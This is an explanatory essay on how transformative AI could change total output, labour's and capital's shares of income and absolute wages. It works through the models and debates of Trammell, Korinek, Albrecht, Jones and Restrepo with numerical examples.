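# Total Resources and Relative Shares in a Transition to Advanced AI

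## Total resources, relative shares and absolute levels

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Economists who study it ask how much more an economy could produce with it, and who would receive the output. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) defines the term more narrowly and technically, as AI that replaces labour well enough for machines and other capital to drive growth on their own. Many models are based on the stronger assumption that AI and robots can do every economically valuable task.

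Papers in this literature often forecast both that the economy will become far richer and that most people, who live mainly from their work, will receive a much smaller fraction of what it produces. Together, these forecasts leave open whether those people become richer or poorer. If workers start with 60 percent of income and the economy grows tenfold, they need only 6 percent of the new total to earn as much as before. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes a scenario from Korinek's work with Donghyun Suh in which output grows more than tenfold in twenty years, while total pay for labour first rises and then drops to almost nothing, leaving workers with less than that 6 percent.

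Total resources are all the income or wealth in an economy, adjusted for price changes. A group's relative share is the fraction of that total it receives or owns. Its absolute level is the amount it receives or owns, also adjusted for price changes.

In a hypothetical economy of ten people with a total income of 100, one person owns all the machines and buildings and receives 40. The other nine work and split 60 evenly, about 6.7 each. AI then triples the total to 300 and cuts the workers' share from 60 to 30 percent. The nine now split 90, or 10 each. Although the workers' share has halved, each worker's income has risen by 50 percent, and the owner's has risen from 40 to 210.

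### Income, wealth and the two kinds of distribution

Income is the money a person receives over a year, and wealth is what they own on a given day, minus debts. A worker without savings has a share of the nation's income but no share of its wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to Trammell in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay he wrote with Dwarkesh Patel. The income from an asset can also rise while its value falls. Trammell expects automation to raise the dividends that a stock index fund pays, but allows that the fund's price might fall.

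Economists split income in two ways. The first is between labour and capital. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) defines the labour share as the fraction of national income that goes to workers as wages, salaries or benefits. The capital share is the rest, which goes to the owners of firms, buildings, equipment and other assets. In the United States, the labour share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, according to official figures cited in the paper. The boundary is a little blurry. A self-employed plumber's earnings, for example, are partly pay for work and partly a return on the van and tools. The economist Alex Tabarrok acknowledges in *The Labor Share Fell. So What?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) that mislabelling such income may account for some of the measured decline.

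The second split is the personal distribution, which is how income or wealth is spread over people. A falling labour share doesn't necessarily mean rising inequality between people, because that depends on who owns the capital. *Income composition inequality* offers an index of how income from capital and work is divided between rich and poor, running from –1 to 1. It equals 1 when the rich live entirely from capital and the poor entirely from work, and 0 when both draw on the two sources in the same proportions. The closer a society is to 1, the more a rise in the profit share widens the income gaps between people.

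Autor and Kausik write that a falling labour share "necessarily" increases inequality, because so few people own much capital. This is a fair description of most countries today, but too strong as a general statement. Norway, which their paper also discusses, is an exception because it puts its oil profits into a national fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens.

The Gini coefficient is the usual summary of a personal distribution. It is the average absolute difference in income across every possible pair of people, divided by twice the mean income. It is 0 when everyone has the same income and close to 1 when one person has everything (0.9 in a population of ten). In the ten-person economy above, the Gini coefficient rises from 0.3 to 0.6 when AI arrives, even though every worker gains. If all ten people had worked equally and owned equal parts of the machines, it would have stayed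 at 0 while the labour share still halved.

For scale, Trammell puts the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

### The identity and the break-even share

The link between these quantities is simple multiplication:

absolute level = relative share × total resources

For workers it reads: average wage = labour share × output per worker. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, lean on this identity throughout their model of the American economy up to 2030, since any two of its terms fix the third. It has a growth-rate form as well:

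growth of the level = growth of the share + growth of the total

This version is exact if growth means the change in the logarithm, and a good approximation for small percentages. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), for example, a 10 percent increase in the stock of AI raises output by about 1.38 percent and lowers labour's share by about 1.0 percent. The wage therefore rises by the difference, roughly 0.35 percent.

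So a group gains in absolute terms whenever the total grows faster than the group's share shrinks. The break-even share marks the boundary:

break-even share = old share × (total without AI ÷ total with AI)

In Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, Tabarrok uses an example to estimate the transfers that would make up any shortfall in workers' income. His example assumes that without AI, real output per person grows by 2 percent a year and labour receives 60 percent of output. If AI raises growth to 5 percent, output after ten years is about 34 percent larger than it would have been without AI, and labour's share can fall to about 45 percent before workers as a group are worse off. At 10 percent growth, output is more than twice as large and the break-even share is about 28 percent.

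The example compares how workers fare with AI to how they would have fared without it. Comparing their future position with what they have today is an easier test to pass, because the economy would have grown even without AI. The table extends the same assumptions to twenty years and shows both comparisons.

| Growth with AI | Years | Total, as a multiple of the total without AI | Break-even share | Share that keeps today's income |
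|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 1.34 | 45% | 37% |
| 10% | 10 | 2.13 | 28% | 23% |
| 5% | 20 | 1.79 | 34% | 23% |
| 10% | 20 | 4.53 | 13% | 9% |

With 5 percent growth and a labour share of 40 percent after ten years, workers would have more than they have now but less than they would have had without AI. People who disagree about whether workers "lose" in such a case may only be using different baselines. Nobody can observe the baseline without AI, so it has to be estimated.

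The share and the level can move in any combination, and recent history has examples of three of the four. Both can rise, as Autor and Kausik find for ten European countries and Japan combined, where the labour share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021 while real wages grew. In the United States, the share has fallen in recent decades while the level has risen. Tabarrok plots total real pay against the labour share and finds pay higher than ever. The share can also rise while the level falls, as it did in the US recessions of 2008 and 2020, when profits shrank more than pay and the labour share reached a local peak.

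The remaining combination, in which both fall although the economy grows, is what people usually fear from AI. It appears in one version of the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. If investors are slow to supply new capital, owners of existing capital can charge more for it and capture much of the gain. Output in 2030 is then 21 percent above its path without AI, but labour's share falls to 41 percent and the average wage is 9 percent lower than it would have been. In the paper's baseline, where the supply of capital is more responsive, output is 32 percent higher and labour's share is 45 percent. That is almost exactly the break-even share, so workers as a group earn about what they would have earned without AI, and nearly all the extra output goes to capital. The scenarios are illustrations, and the paper attaches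 no probabilities to them.

The identity is an accounting relation and does not explain causes. Tabarrok mocks calculations of what workers would be earning if labour's share had held steady and output had grown just as much. He is right if more productive machines both raised output and lowered labour's share, because workers could not then have had the steady share and the larger output together. His criticism fails when the share falls for other reasons. Autor and Kausik note that if firms use market power to push the share down, workers lose, with no extra output to compensate them.

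### Ratios and gaps

The absolute gap between two groups' incomes can widen while the ratio stays the same. Suppose one country has an income of 80,000 dollars per person and another has 2,000, and both incomes grow by 10 percent a year for twenty years. They multiply by about 6.7, reaching about 538,000 and 13,500 dollars. The ratio stays at 40, while the gap grows from 78,000 to about 525,000 dollars. For the gap to be 78,000 dollars after twenty years, the poor country's income would have to grow by about 31 percent a year.

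Relative shares and the Gini coefficient both depend on the ratio between incomes, so multiplying everyone's income by the same number changes neither. If all incomes grow very quickly at the same rate, a person who cares about the gap will see inequality rising rapidly while the standard measures stay flat. A person who looks only at the poor country will see incomes rising faster than almost any country has ever managed. This case is plausible. Trammell expects that under full automation, when machines can produce every good or a close substitute for it without human labour, countries' relative incomes would stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person they started with.

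### Two ways the identity misleads

The identity describes a group, and parts of a group can lose heavily even when its total or average rises. In the baseline version of the extreme scenario, the average wage in 2030 is 9.7 percent above its path without AI. But wages in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) are 11.5 percent lower, while wages in all other occupations are 33.6 percent higher. Cognitive employment falls too, by 21.5 percent, so total pay in those occupations drops by 31 percent.

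The average wage is up by nearly 10 percent, but labour's total income is up by only half a percent. This is because unemployment reaches 11.9 percent of the labour force, against a normal 3.8 percent, and the average wage covers only people who have jobs. The model also understates how much outcomes would vary between workers, since it pays everyone within each of its two groups the same wage. Tabarrok similarly concedes that, in his own arithmetic, labour's total income can hold steady while particular occupations suffer big losses.

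Prices cause the other problem, because a group's real level of resources depends on the prices of what it buys, and different groups buy different things. American pay rose by 2.6 percent in the second quarter of 2026, but oil prices drove inflation that spring and summer, and Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune (2026) that the raise amounted to a "flat to slight contraction" in real terms.

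AI could make such differences much larger, because it would not lower all prices equally. Korinek expects that computers and robots may become cheaper relative to other things, while energy, food and housing may become more expensive, since the supply of land and raw materials is hard to increase. Suppose everyone's income rises by 20 percent, rents double, and all other prices fall by 20 percent. A household that used to spend 10 percent of its income on rent can now buy about 30 percent more than before, while one that spent 40 percent can buy about 6 percent less. The second household may do slightly better than that by moving somewhere smaller. Adjusting the two households' incomes with an official price index based on average spending would show the same change in purchasing power for both.

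### The argument for extreme inequality

With these distinctions in hand, one can set out the argument that AI will lead to extreme inequality. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) has a compact version, and Trammell's essay a long one. It runs through four premises:

1. Machines substitute for labour. Once capital can do the work without people, piling up more of it no longer pushes wages up enough to protect labour's share, and capital's share of income rises towards 100 percent.
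2. Few people own the capital. Everyone has one brain and nobody can accumulate more of them, so earning power from work is spread fairly widely. Ownership of capital is concentrated, and ownership of AI services more so.
3. Wealth compounds unequally. The rich save a larger part of their income, and they can earn higher returns, partly because some of the best investments are closed to small savers.
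4. Nothing offsets this. Governments do not tax and redistribute capital heavily, the rich do not give most of it away, and no war or spendthrift heir breaks up the fortunes.

If capital takes all income and everyone holds the same mix of assets, income becomes as unequal as wealth already is. On Trammell's figures, the American Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75 and could stop there. It would keep rising year after year only if saving or returns were unequal, and the rise would continue for generations only if nothing offset it.

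The conclusion is about relative shares. Trammell says in a note to the essay that under full automation people may still work and absolute wages "may even be very high". He and Korinek find in their review that wages could rise or fall. Someone can accept all four premises and still expect most people to be better off than they are now.

The argument depends mostly on machines substituting for labour. Concentrated ownership of something makes incomes unequal only if that thing earns a large share of all income. Trammell observes that two private firms grow 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, and that this has almost no effect on the distribution of income because carrots are a tiny part of the economy. Capital has historically earned between 20 and 40 percent of income in rich countries, and the argument holds only if that share rises far higher and stays there.

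## When machines replace labour: what decides capital's share of income

Owners of capital usually keep adding to it, but owning more does not guarantee them a larger share of income. Each new machine competes with the existing ones and pushes down what they earn. Capital's share rises only if its quantity grows proportionally more than its earnings per unit fall relative to wages.

Trammell and Patel use hammers and oases to show how owners of capital can lose by accumulating more of it. A worker with two hands gets little from a third hammer, so once everyone has enough, extra hammers earn their owners almost nothing, while workers become the scarce input and can ask for higher wages. Owners of oases in a desert have the same problem. Each gains by digging another well, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls by more than the quantity rises, and together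 they earn less. Hammer owners would not face this limit if hammers could swing themselves.

### The formula

The elasticity of substitution puts a number on the effect. If wages rise by 5 percent relative to the cost of renting machines, and firms respond by using 10 percent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. Many models use a production function in which this elasticity, σ, is constant:

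Y = [a × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and a is a weight between 0 and 1. (At σ = 1 the formula breaks down, and its limit is the Cobb–Douglas function, K^a × L^(1−a).) In competitive markets a unit of capital earns what it adds to output, which is a × (Y/K)^(1/σ), and a unit of labour earns (1−a) × (Y/L)^(1/σ). Multiplying these by K and L gives the two groups' total incomes. Dividing one by the other makes Y cancel out:

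capital income ÷ labour income = a/(1−a) × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

The sign of the exponent determines whether more capital per worker raises or lowers capital's share. If σ is below 1, capital and labour are gross complements, the exponent is negative, and the share falls. If σ is above 1, they are gross substitutes, the exponent is positive, and the share rises. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* derives the same rule for AI, whose expansion lowers labour's share only if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is above 1.

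Suppose capital starts with a third of income, so the ratio of capital income to labour income is 0.5, and capital per worker then grows tenfold with no change in technology.

| Elasticity | Capital income ÷ labour income | Capital share | Output | Total capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 5% | × 1.4 | × 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 33% | × 2.2 | × 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 61% | × 3.0 | × 5.4 |

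At an elasticity of 0.5, the owners have ten times as much capital, but their income from it falls to a fifth of what it was. Wages rise in every row of the table.

Capital per worker has grown enormously since the Industrial Revolution, yet capital's share of income has not collapsed to 5 percent. The usual explanation is that most inventions make labour go further, as if there were more workers, so capital per "effective" worker has changed much less. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that in American private business between 1950 and 2023, the productivity term for labour grew by 2.3 percent a year while the term for capital shrank by 1.0 percent a year.

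### Piketty and the past

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Thomas Piketty argued that without strong redistribution, wealth concentrates from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. Accumulation widens income gaps in this way only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1. If it is below 1, the rich reduce their own share of income by saving. Trammell and Patel hold that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right under full automation.

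Their main statistical evidence is *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020), a review that pools 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. It puts the long-run elasticity for the whole American economy between 0.45 and 0.87. In the tenfold example, that range would leave capital with between 3 and 26 percent of income. A larger review, *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022), collected 3,186 estimates with an average of 0.9. That average drops to 0.3 after corrections for publication bias and two problems of method.

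Trammell and Patel add some indirect evidence that capital and labour have so far been hard to substitute for each other. Capital's share has been roughly steady for a very long time. That would be a coincidence if either input could easily replace the other, but if production needs both, it is no more surprising than equal spending on left and right shoes. Among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have also concentrated on saving labour, which suggests that labour was the bottleneck, since a firm with a hundred workers and a thousand equivalent robots would gain ten times as much from a 1 percent improvement in the robots as from the same improvement in the workers. And if capital could already grow without more workers, better technology should have kept speeding up growth, but the leading economies have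 grown at a fairly steady rate.

Piketty's evidence showed that Britain and France had less capital relative to output in the mid-twentieth century than before or since, and that capital's share of income was lower then too. Rognlie (2016) attributes much of this pattern to housing. Outside housing, capital's share fell and later recovered by roughly the same amount. He also thinks the elasticities that Piketty's account requires are improbable.

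Equitable Growth's *Thomas Piketty, depreciation and the elasticity of substitution* points to dissenting work by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who put the elasticity above 1 and link the worldwide decline in labour's share to cheaper capital goods. Most studies disagree with them, but the reviews mostly cover buildings and conventional machinery, and it isn't clear how much they reveal about AI. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models developing economies, reports no direct estimates of the elasticity between AI and workers for Latin America. It tries values from 0.8 to 1.6, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) warns that the economy-wide elasticity may not be stable.

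### What full automation would change

Trammell and Patel argue that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was low in the past because machines needed people to run them, and that this need will end. A robot that can do everything a worker does needs no operator, so robots stay useful as they multiply, and the share of income going to their owners approaches 100 percent.

Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, an essay by Trammell, states that labour's share falls towards zero in every canonical model of automation if automation goes far enough. This is almost a matter of arithmetic, because machines that can do everything people can, and that outnumber them, will together earn more than people do, just as all non-Italians together earn more than all Italians. The argument still holds if some people keep their jobs, since full automation requires only a close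 substitute for each good. It might fail if buyers insisted on human-intrinsic goods, such as live concerts.

Trammell and Patel also doubt that societies could avoid this by steering technology towards machines that assist workers. If growth continues and labour keeps a fixed fraction of income, wages must rise without limit. Eventually they will exceed the cost of any machine that can replace a person, however expensive at first. The argument is strong if such a machine is possible at some finite price and growth continues until wages reach that price.

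### Albrecht's objection

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that AI will make it easier to substitute capital for labour, and that capital's share will then rise as capital accumulates. But he disputes that a rising share must reach 100 percent, because it can climb from 30 percent to 70 and then stay there.

Albrecht analyses capital in terms of supply and demand. The more capital firms have, the less they will pay for another unit. Savers supply it as long as the return covers depreciation plus a reward for waiting, which he puts at 3 to 5 percent a year. Accumulation stops when another machine would earn less than this required return. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, returns fall towards zero as capital accumulates, so they eventually drop below the required return. If it is above 1, returns level off above zero, and capital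 can grow forever only if that level is higher than the required return.

According to Albrecht, labour's share can reach zero in two ways. First, capital and labour could be perfect substitutes (an infinite elasticity of substitution), with people having no comparative advantage in any task. Second, workers could keep earning something while capital grows without bound and its income dwarfs theirs. The second way requires the return on capital to stay above the depreciation rate plus the rate at which people discount the future, at every level of capital.

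He sets out three scenarios:

- **Scenario A, historical.** Capital and labour are complements. Returns fall steeply, accumulation stops, and capital's share stays at around 30 to 40 percent.
- **Scenario B, transition.** Substitution is easy and capital's share rises, perhaps to 50, 60 or 70 percent. Returns still meet the hurdle at some point, and labour still matters.
- **Scenario C, zero-labour endpoint.** Returns never fall to the hurdle. Capital grows without bound and labour's share approaches zero.

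Albrecht complains that Trammell and Patel go straight from easy substitution to Scenario C without considering Scenario B, where the economy might spend a long time even if it is heading for C.

Under the constant-elasticity formula, labour can keep a substantial share of income even when capital and labour are gross substitutes. Suppose the elasticity of substitution is 2, capital's share is one third, and the capital stock is worth two and a half years of output. Capital then earns about 13 percent a year before depreciation, and this return falls towards a floor of 4.4 percent as capital accumulates. If machines lose 5 percent of their value each year and savers require a 3 percent return after depreciation, accumulation stops when the return before depreciation reaches 8 percent. By then, capital per worker has grown about sixfold, and capital receives 56 percent of income and labour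 44 percent.

The rapid technical progress that makes machines better substitutes for people also raises the hurdle, because it makes existing machines lose value faster. A graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI, loses value mainly because next year's model is better. Albrecht suggests 5 percent a year for physical wear and another 20 to 30 percent for obsolescence. If total depreciation is 30 percent and impatience is 3 percent, the hurdle is 33 percent, and each additional machine must beat it no matter how many already exist.

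### Machines that build machines

Trammell and Patel compare a fully automated economy to a world of self-replicating robot factories. Albrecht thinks that talk of robots building robots combines several separate claims: that machines need fewer workers, avoid other bottlenecks such as energy and materials, are cheaper to produce, and can operate anywhere. He agrees that each would increase the amount of capital, but says that whether returns would stay above the hurdle forever depends on quantities.

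As a rough calculation, suppose a complex of factories, mines and power stations can build a copy of itself without human labour. If this takes one year, the complex earns 100 percent a year before depreciation, well above even the 33 percent threshold. If it takes four years, the complex earns 25 percent, which is below that threshold but above one of 8 percent. To meet the 33 percent threshold, the complex must copy itself in less than about three years. Nobody has built such a complex, so its copying time is a guess, but the condition is less exotic than "returns above 33 percent forever" makes it sound, at least until the copies run short of land, energy or ore.

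Obsolescence is also a weaker barrier than Albrecht suggests. A chip becomes obsolete because the same money buys a better one next year. If that continues, a dollar's worth of new equipment produces more each year, while the hurdle stays at 33 percent. In the numerical example, the floor on returns would have to rise about sevenfold, from 4.4 to 33 percent. For equipment whose price for a given performance falls by 25 percent a year, that would take seven years. Most capital improves far more slowly, so the whole economy would take much longer. If progress stops, obsolescence stops too, and the hurdle drops back to 8 percent. Obsolescence can therefore delay Scenario C, but preventing it requires something that stays scarce however good the machines become.

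A shortage of land (Albrecht's example) or raw materials could well stop accumulation, but it would not necessarily help workers, because the extra income would go to the owners of the scarce resource. Trammell and Patel put natural resources at about 5 percent of world income today. They expect this share to stay low for a long time and then approach 100 percent as robot factories and solar panels fill the planet.

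A limit on capital does not guarantee labour a large share either. If there are 99 robots for every worker and each does the same work as a person, workers get 1 percent of the combined income from labour and robots, even if no more robots can be built. When machines are perfect substitutes for workers, as in this example, people can still earn what it would cost to hire a machine for the same work. Albrecht is therefore mistaken in treating labour as worthless in this case however much capital there is. Labour's share falls to zero only as machines become extremely numerous or extremely cheap.

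A thought experiment by the economist Garett Jones, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026), reaches the opposite conclusion. If AI makes capital as plentiful as air, capital is free and its share of income is zero. The post presents this as a reductio, not a forecast. The blogger Zvi replies in *Dos Capital* that labour competing with a free perfect substitute would also be worth nothing.

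Zvi is just as impatient with Albrecht. He thinks the conclusion follows from Trammell and Patel's premises by basic maths, and sees no point in asking how easily capital substitutes for labour once it has replaced labour altogether. That objection is fair for a fully automated economy, but Albrecht is mostly writing about the decades before, when the question still makes sense.

Albrecht's second route to a zero labour share has a more technical problem. It requires an elasticity above 1, but in a model by the economists Ray and Mookherjee, labour's share can fall to zero through capital accumulation alone, even if capital and labour are very poor substitutes within each sector. Wages can grow without limit at the same time. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), capital's share approaches 100 percent although tasks are complements, because machines keep taking over more of them. Low elasticities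 in past data therefore don't rule out a very high capital share later.

### Weak links

Charles Jones, who co-wrote the study of past automation, argues that the tasks machines cannot yet do will hold everything else back. He calls these tasks weak links. A standard example of a weak link is the rubber O-ring whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his February talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he argues that bottlenecks create scarcity and therefore earn high returns. As long as some essential tasks still need people, labour is the bottleneck.

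In Jones and Tonetti's model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within any one task, so firms use whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution across tasks is only 0.3, so a huge amount of one task cannot make up for a lack of another. Capital's share falls when machines get better at tasks they already do, because the price of those tasks collapses, but it rises when machines take over new tasks.

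Computers are an example of the first effect. Their owners' share of American business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently, even though computing power grew enormously. For the economy as a whole, the two effects have nearly balanced. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, while capital's share rose only from 35 to 42 percent.

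The same logic limits the gains in output. If machines could do an infinite amount of software work, which is about 2 percent of the economy, output would rise by at most 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 or less. Doing the same for all cognitive labour, which Jones and Tonetti take to be a third of the economy, would raise output by about 19 percent at an elasticity of 0.3. These calculations hold everything else fixed, so they leave out any inventions the extra cognitive work might produce, which the full model includes.

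In that model, capital's eventual share of income depends on the last few percent of tasks. If machines eventually do everything, the share rises to 100 percent and growth explodes. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, the share falls to zero, because the output of the other 97 percent becomes almost free. If the fraction of tasks that need people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, capital's share settles at around 36 percent.

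It could be a long time before anyone knows which case applies. When Jones and Tonetti assume that machines improve at the pace typical of American business since 1950, growth and income look almost identical in all three cases for the next 75 years. Growth is only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. When they assume instead that all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks require people.

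The slower version relies on thin evidence. To measure which tasks firms had automated and when, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they call the measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half the tool's estimate, their lower bound for how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The slower version also extrapolates from earlier machines, and the two sides disagree about whether AI resembles them. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), agrees with much of Jones's reasoning but thinks automation will come sooner than Jones assumes, and so expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the gap between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take weak links.

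That dispute is about the path. Jones thinks explosive growth is possible but expects it to come slowly, while his critics expect the same bottlenecks to ease sooner. Jones and Tonetti run all three cases, which leaves open a question about the endpoint, whether any essential task will always need people. Albrecht makes an argument about each. He doubts that returns could stay above the hurdle forever, which is a claim about the endpoint and is most convincing if something stays scarce however good the machines become. His argument for Scenario B is about the path and is much stronger, because an economy moving from a capital share of 40 percent towards 100 has to pass through 60 and 80, possibly over decades.

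## How wages can rise while labour's share falls

In the tenfold-capital example with an elasticity of substitution of 2, labour's share of income falls from 67 to about 39 percent, but output grows to 2.96 times its original level, so the wage rises by 72 percent. At that output, workers would earn less than they did at the start only if labour's share fell below 22.5 percent.

Workers gain because owners of machines compete with each other. The first machines a firm installs add more to production than the last ones, but each machine earns only what the last one adds, and the difference goes to workers. In this example, earnings per machine fall by 46 percent. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* splits the change in wages into a productivity effect, which raises demand for labour as output expands, and a displacement effect, as capital takes over work. The displacement effect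 equals the fall in labour's share.

Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, prove a more general result, assuming constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output), competitive markets and an interest rate that new technology leaves unchanged. Under these assumptions, any improvement in technology raises the wage if there is only one kind of worker. If there are many kinds, at least one kind gains, and the average wage rises as long as machines and other investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. In most data, their relative price is falling.

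Their method compares economies that have finished adjusting to a technology. They concede that it may not apply to robots that can do everything people can, because labour would no longer be scarce.

### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025) studies that case in *We Won't be Missed*. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning that people know how to do every kind of economically valuable work with some finite amount of compute. Compute here means the computing capacity available to run AI systems, plus the energy and machines involved in physical work. He also assumes that the stock of compute grows without limit.

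Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, or its price will rise without limit. His examples include producing energy and maintaining infrastructure. Supplementary work can stay fixed while everything else grows. He suggests crafts, hospitality, design and academic economics as examples of this kind.

Firms eventually automate all the bottleneck work, and comparative advantage doesn't prevent this. If people specialised in what they do relatively best and left the rest to machines, the machines' part of production would keep growing while the human part stayed the same size. Each extra unit of the work left to people would become so valuable that firms would divert compute to doing it.

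After that point, compute and people no longer multiply each other's output. They simply add up. If all work is bottleneck work, the formula is:

output = A × (compute + compute-equivalent of all workers)

A worker's compute-equivalent is the compute needed to replace them in the most demanding task they can do. Their wage is that amount times A, the output from one unit of compute.

Suppose an economy has 50 analysts and 50 nurses, and its output is 100 × √(analysis × nursing). Without AI, it produces 5,000 and everyone earns 50. With AI, one unit of compute can replace an analyst, and four units can replace a nurse.

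| Compute | Output | Analyst's wage | Nurse's wage | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 5,000 | 50 | 50 | 5,000 | 100% |
| 150 | 10,000 | 25 | 100 | 6,250 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 31,250 | 25 | 100 | 6,250 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 256,250 | 25 | 100 | 6,250 | 2.4% |

Total wages end up 25 percent higher than without AI, although analysts lose half their pay. Once compute reaches 150 units, wages stop changing and all further growth goes to the owners of compute.

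This ceiling also limits wages for supplementary work that people still do. If a worker cost more than the compute needed to replace them, firms would use the compute. Restrepo applies the same reasoning to therapists and doctors. He thinks enough compute could make up for the missing human touch, so replacing these workers would take a large but finite amount of compute.

Labour's share tends to zero, but this could take a while. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^21 operations per second for all the world's computers and 10^16 to 10^18 for one human brain. On these estimates, eight billion brains have between 80,000 and 8 million times the computing power of all the computers. If replacing a person takes as much compute as a brain provides, and compute doubles every year, computers would need 16 to 23 years to catch up. The model's ceiling on labour's share would not fall to one half until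 then. This would happen sooner if AI systems could do the work with less compute than a brain.

Wages level off in this version because only the quantity of compute grows. Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does scientific research. In his equations, better technology raises the value of labour and compute by the same proportion, so wages grow without limit even as labour's share goes to zero. How fast wages grow depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If compute grows at 20 percent a year and that difficulty has a middling value (2, in his notation), wages would grow at about 10 percent a year and output at about 30 percent.

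### The no-AGI zone

Restrepo proves that total wages in the AGI economy can never be lower than they were before AGI. Suppose a representative tenth of the workforce moved to a zone without AI and produced everything in the old way. With constant returns to scale, they would make a tenth of the old output. Output in the rest of the economy would fall by what their work had added, which equals their wages in a competitive market. Competitive markets already get the most output from the available resources, so the move cannot raise total output. The workers' wages before the move must therefore have been at least a tenth of the old output.

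In the example, five analysts and five nurses would make 500 in the zone, but they earn 625 outside it. If they earned only 400 outside, moving them into the zone would raise total output, so the economy could not have been efficient before the move.

The proof requires compute and labour to be the only scarce inputs. People in the zone would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid data centres for both. Restrepo accepts that the argument then no longer holds, though he expects AGI to increase the supply of such inputs. He adds that wages and returns to land would still rise when counted together, since "we own these other factors just as we own labor", but tenants who own no land would not receive the returns to it.

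Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make the same point about rare minerals, space and energy in *Discussion*, a published response to the paper. They also question Restrepo's comparison of full automation with an economy that has no compute, since today's workers already use a great deal of it. They think it is unclear whether workers would gain by going from partial to full automation, and cite research by Autor and Thompson which found that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

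The starting point also explains much of the apparent conflict between Restrepo and *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), which finds that wages collapse at full automation no matter how much people save. In its basic model, one unit of capital can do the same work as one worker in any automated task, so at full automation a worker earns only what a unit of capital earns. The wage would be the same if the economy had no capital at all. Wages therefore collapse to the level that Restrepo proves they cannot go below. His result holds under its assumptions, but it guarantees only that workers will be no poorer than people without machines.

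How low that level is depends on the model. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell calls Korinek and Suh's calculation of it misguided, because the result depends on which parameter of the production function they hold fixed as machines become perfect substitutes for people. A different choice would give an arbitrarily different wage.

### Smooth and jagged transitions

Restrepo describes two extreme paths to the AGI economy. On the first, people know how to automate a task before they have enough compute to make it worthwhile. Firms then start with the tasks that need the least compute, and workers move gradually to the remaining tasks. A group's wages can fall for a time while firms automate one of its tasks, but they never change suddenly, and total wages rise throughout. The result assumes that more of one kind of work makes the other kinds more valuable.

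On this path, as compute grows from 0 to 150, the analysts' pay falls from 50 to 25 and the nurses' pay rises from 50 to 100. Total wages rise steadily from 5,000 to 6,250.

On the second path, compute is plentiful but the algorithms are missing, so each breakthrough takes effect at once. Suppose compute has already reached 450, but nobody yet knows how to automate nursing. Nurses are extremely scarce and earn 158, while analysts earn 16. When someone finds the algorithm, nurses' pay immediately drops to 100 and analysts' pay rises to 25. Output rises by 11 percent, but total wages fall by 28 percent. Total wages are still 25 percent higher than in the economy without AI, as Restrepo's proof requires.

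In Restrepo's model, a group of workers always takes a sudden pay cut when an algorithm becomes available for the last task that only they could do. Automating an earlier task can raise or lower their pay.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, thinks the present looks more like this second path. He points to the high pay of skilled trades and reports that construction workers on data-centre projects earn about $81,800 a year, roughly 32 percent more than those on other projects. The premium is weak evidence for his reading, because firms are paying it to get more compute, which suggests that compute is scarce too.

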